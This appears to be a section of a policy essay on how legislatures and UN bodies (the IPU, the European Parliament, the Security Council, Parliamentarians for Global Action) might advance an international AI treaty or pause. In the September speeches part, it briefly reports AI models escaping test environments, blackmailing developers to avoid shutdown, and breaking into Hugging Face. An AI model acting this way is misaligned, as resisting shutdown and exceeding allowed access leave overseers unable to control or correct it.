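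Regional assemblies tend to follow their governments. At a meeting of Southeast Asian legislators in November, Ferdinand Hernandez, a senior member of the Philippine House of Representatives, called for cooperation against the "growing threat" of AI. But he said the legislators would base their resolutions on what the region's governments decided, according to the Daily Tribune's *Hernandez*.

### The Inter-Parliamentary Union's texts

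The IPU's assembly unanimously adopted its main resolution on AI, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy*, in Geneva on 17 October 2024. A Canadian and a Tanzanian legislator presented it to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 countries, according to the Canadian Group of the IPU (2024). The resolution calls on parliaments to adopt strong laws on the creation and use of AI and to help set global standards. It also covers compensation for victims, fake intimate images, job losses and cybersecurity. It does not propose a pause or a ban, and its preamble calls for respect for national sovereignty and for responsible innovation.

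One of the resolution's 25 points could complicate a pause. It urges parliaments to oppose the "international decoupling of data sets and AI models", to prevent censorship and keep AI open to everyone. A treaty like MIRI's draft, which would bar imports of AI services from non-parties, would cause some decoupling. Legislators who cited the resolution in support of such a treaty would have to explain why that decoupling should be an exception.

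At a conference in Malaysia in November 2025, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries asked governments and companies to agree quickly on how AI should be made safe and which "red lines" it must never cross (*Kuala Lumpur Declaration*, 2025). They did not specify those lines, and none of their 13 recommendations mentions red lines, a pause or a ban. The recommendations call on parliaments to train their members, review existing laws, create oversight bodies and take part in international talks, among other things.

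The declaration set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for parliaments to report their progress and 1 August for the organisers to publish a status report. Kenya's delegation wrote a report for its Speaker, the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference*, whose contents include the declaration and the delegation's own recommendations.

In April 2026 an IPU committee meeting in Istanbul adopted a shorter motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). It asks parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, exchange experience, join international talks and strengthen their expertise, but it leaves out the red lines.

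The IPU has since paid more attention to extreme risks from AI. Its page on AI now mentions "potential extinction-level events", and it has published a brief on what parliaments can do about such risks. It describes the brief as practical steps towards democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety. A related webinar in 2026, *Extreme risks from AI*, covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. In the invitation, the IPU described the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 for a binding international agreement with outright prohibitions, but did not endorse its demands. The IPU said elected representatives should help decide how much risk a society accepts.

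| Text or event | Who adopted or held it | Main request | Pause or prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, October 2024 | IPU assembly, unanimously | National laws and global standards | No |
| Kuala Lumpur Declaration, November 2025 | Conference of legislators and staff | Agreement on safety measures and red lines | Limits, but unspecified |
| Motion, April 2026 | IPU committee | Carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations | No |
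| Webinar on extreme risks, 2026 | IPU and partners | Public debate on unacceptable risks | Discusses prohibitions without endorsing them |

### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament has more power than the IPU, because voters elect it directly and it helps make EU law. The EU also needs Parliament's consent to conclude most important treaties. In 2012, Parliament rejected an international agreement against counterfeiting by 478 votes to 39, although the EU and 22 member states had already signed it. The agreement never took effect. Parliament could also reject an AI treaty, whether weak or strict.

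On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security and society, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and wanted the EU to take a leading role. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, The Brussels Times reported. It is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* notes. Most of the text concerns the use of AI in elections and public administration.

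The phrase "modelled on nuclear non-proliferation" leaves open whether the countries leading in AI would also have to stop. An AI treaty that copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's distinction between five nuclear powers and everyone else might prevent new countries from developing the most powerful systems while the United States and China continued, which would not be a pause. Such a treaty would also be hard to reconcile with the resolution's request that the EU "scale up European technology" and make itself less dependent on foreign AI. The requests for a treaty and for more European technology are compatible only if the treaty covers the most dangerous systems and leaves Europe free to build the rest.

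In April, the Parliament's committee on constitutional affairs had invited members of national parliaments from EU and candidate countries to discuss a possible international convention on AI, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). The committee backed the non-proliferation proposal in early October.

At a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October, members of the European Parliament disagreed about how to govern AI, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules for the United States and China, built on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that so far relies on a voluntary code of conduct. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed compulsory testing before sale and inspections like those of the International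 Atomic Energy Agency. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, responded to the calls for tighter rules by saying that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules.

Voss's proposal would supply the inspectors that a pause needs, but they would check products before they reach the market. Like the EU's AI Act, the proposal would miss a dangerous model that a company trained only for its own use.

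### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. Neither covers military AI programmes, which rival governments would worry about most under a pause.

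The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its experts can describe a danger but cannot, as a panel, recommend a pause. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, and its first report in 1990 still helped governments agree on a climate convention two years later. An agreed account of the facts can make negotiations easier even without a recommendation. The General Assembly approved the AI panel's membership by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, but the United States voted against it.

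On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which wants more than the panel can propose. He called on every country to license AI development, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

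The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Governments don't negotiate a treaty there, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The IPU held a side event on parliamentary oversight with examples from several countries. According to the IPU (2026), Jordan had built its rules from separate legal instruments, while Romania had a proposal for a parliamentary AI committee. These examples can help a parliament that is starting from nothing, but they concern national regulation and gave governments no common limit to adopt.

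### The September speeches

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, leaders described the danger in similar terms but asked for different responses. Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing", while President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. In Geneva that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for binding rules and clear limits. Kumari reports in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity* that he considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. By that standard, the models that broke into Hugging Face were already too powerful.

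President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

He objected to global control but still agreed to a dialogue with China the same week. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, presented a milder version of the same policy to the Security Council. He opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to build its own expertise, with international cooperation limited to sharing best practices. This administration might therefore accept a treaty between Washington and Beijing more readily than one run by a UN agency.

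### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. The day before, an OpenAI executive said Altman would ask for common ways to measure AI capabilities and judge companies' safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Amodei called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. In his essay eleven days earlier, he had called for a slower pace, but none of these four measures would slow development.

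The governments' positions differed more than the executives' did. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency procedures and cross-border cooperation. France asked for an international framework, and Britain promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency.

The meeting was a briefing, at which members normally make statements and do not vote. The Council had already met on the subject in 2023, when China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and in 2024, when the US secretary of state chaired the session. A European diplomat told Reuters that loss of control over AI fell "squarely" within the Council's mandate, because interacting algorithms might one day start a war.

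If the Council agreed with him and found a threat to international peace, it could impose binding duties on every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto. In 2004 the Council used this power to pass Resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments did not have to ratify the resolution and could not opt out of it.

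A similar resolution could require every country to make training above a fixed limit a crime. Unlike a treaty, it would bind even states that refused to agree to it. But the United States and China would both have to accept the limit first, so the Council could only extend a deal between them to the rest of the world.

Even then, enforcement could weaken. States report on their own compliance with Resolution 1540, and many have been slow to pass the laws it requires. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN's independent monitoring of them ended. A resolution on AI would be less vulnerable to such a veto if its monitoring did not need periodic renewal.

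### Parliamentarians for Global Action and the International Criminal Court

Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA) shows what legislators can do for a treaty that governments have already negotiated. Its more than a thousand members are legislators who join as individuals. PGA can therefore campaign for causes that many of their colleagues oppose, whereas an IPU delegation has to represent a whole parliament.

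The best-known cause of Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA) is the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. At the UN General Assembly in 1989, Arthur Robinson, a PGA member and then prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, revived the idea of a permanent court. States adopted the court's treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998. PGA's members then asked ministers in their own countries when they would ratify it, sponsored the necessary changes to criminal law and met regularly to compare progress. In the Dominican Republic, the legislator Minou Tavárez Mirabal championed ratification, which came in 2005.

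The treaty needed 60 ratifications to take effect and received them within four years. By January 2025 it had 125 parties. PGA says its members contributed to well over half of these ratifications.

Countries where PGA contributed to ratification may have ratified without it. A coalition of hundreds of campaign groups also lobbied for the court, and the European Union pressed its trading partners to join. PGA was also more likely to have active members in democracies that were already sympathetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had members in 100 countries and 70 of them ratified. If 60 would have done so anyway, the members made the difference in ten countries, even if they contributed to all 70 ratifications.

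The Philippines signed the treaty in 2000, but for years the government did not ask the Senate to approve it, despite support from some legislators. A new president, Benigno Aquino, sent it to the Senate in 2011, and senators approved it by 17 votes to 1. His decision removed the main obstacle, though years of work among legislators may help explain the lopsided vote.

In the Philippines, a term of the treaty behind the International Criminal Court did more than legislators' support for joining it. The Senate had approved the treaty, but that did not stop President Rodrigo Duterte from announcing the country's withdrawal in 2018, a month after the court's prosecutor began examining killings in his war on drugs. Under the treaty, however, the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member, and in March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte and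 sent him to The Hague.

Malaysia shows the risk of joining a treaty too quickly. Its government joined the Rome Statute in March 2019 and reversed the decision a month later, after protests from royalty and the opposition. The reversal comes close to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, because the government had joined before it had enough support at home. A group like PGA is best suited to building that support.

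Parliamentarians for Global Action could do similar work for an AI treaty, but there is no treaty yet to ratify. On AI, it has so far stressed legislators' role in regulating the technology while protecting human rights and democracy.

### A caucus for a pause

None of the organisations described here is a standing cross-national caucus for an AI pause. ControlAI's supporters in Britain, Canada and elsewhere back separate national campaigns and have no common officers or programme, so they are not one either. It is unclear whether legislators have formed a small group elsewhere.

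Speakers at the IPU's webinar included Lori Trahan of the US House, Brando Benifei of the European Parliament, Greg McLean of the Canadian House of Commons and Andrei Baciu of the Romanian parliament. They could easily keep in touch, but Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and Benifei helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, and neither measure would pause development. To attract members like these, a caucus would probably have to start with incident reporting and testing. If it insisted on a pause, it would start with fewer members.

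PGA's model suits the smaller kind, because individual legislators can join without waiting for their parliaments to agree. Members could coordinate their bills and compare their ministers' answers, so that a government could not tell its parliament that a foreign government was blocking talks when that government was saying the reverse.

### Who speaks for whom

One objection is that legislators have no mandate to settle world policy at a conference. The IPU also includes parliaments from countries without free elections. China's delegates can't vote against the Communist Party, so their approval of a text shows that the party tolerates it but is weak evidence of what Chinese voters want.

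For a treaty, though, the party's view is useful information. According to the IPU's list of amendments, China, India and Russia were among 26 delegations that proposed changes to its 2024 resolution. The assembly then adopted the resolution unanimously. These texts also have no legal force until a national parliament acts on them, so they don't take away anyone's vote at home. Altman himself used a version of the democratic argument when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

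The absence of the United States is a harder objection to answer. Congress left the IPU in the late 1990s, and members such as Trahan can speak at its events but do not represent Congress there. Supporters of international bodies can point out that the criminal court opened without the United States, China or Russia. It could open without them because it can prosecute crimes on its members' territory even when outsiders commit them. In 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportation of children from Ukraine. Members of an AI treaty would have no comparable authority over a training run in Texas or Shanghai. They could withhold supplies or exclude the resulting model from their markets, but the training could go on.

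The last complaint is that declarations change nothing. In a speech to an AI summit, the IPU itself called international governance of AI "fragmented and short on binding commitments". It counted parliamentary action on AI in 57 countries in late 2025 and by more than 60 parliaments a few months later. Those figures include inquiries and consultations as well as laws, and many of the parliaments would have acted without the IPU's advice. The best reply is that a shared text gives legislators something to hold ministers to, as the Kenyan delegation's report might, but this works only if the text is specific. A minister can satisfy the Kuala Lumpur Declaration by saying that the government supports red lines, but would have to answer yes or no if asked to support a limit of 10²⁴ operations.
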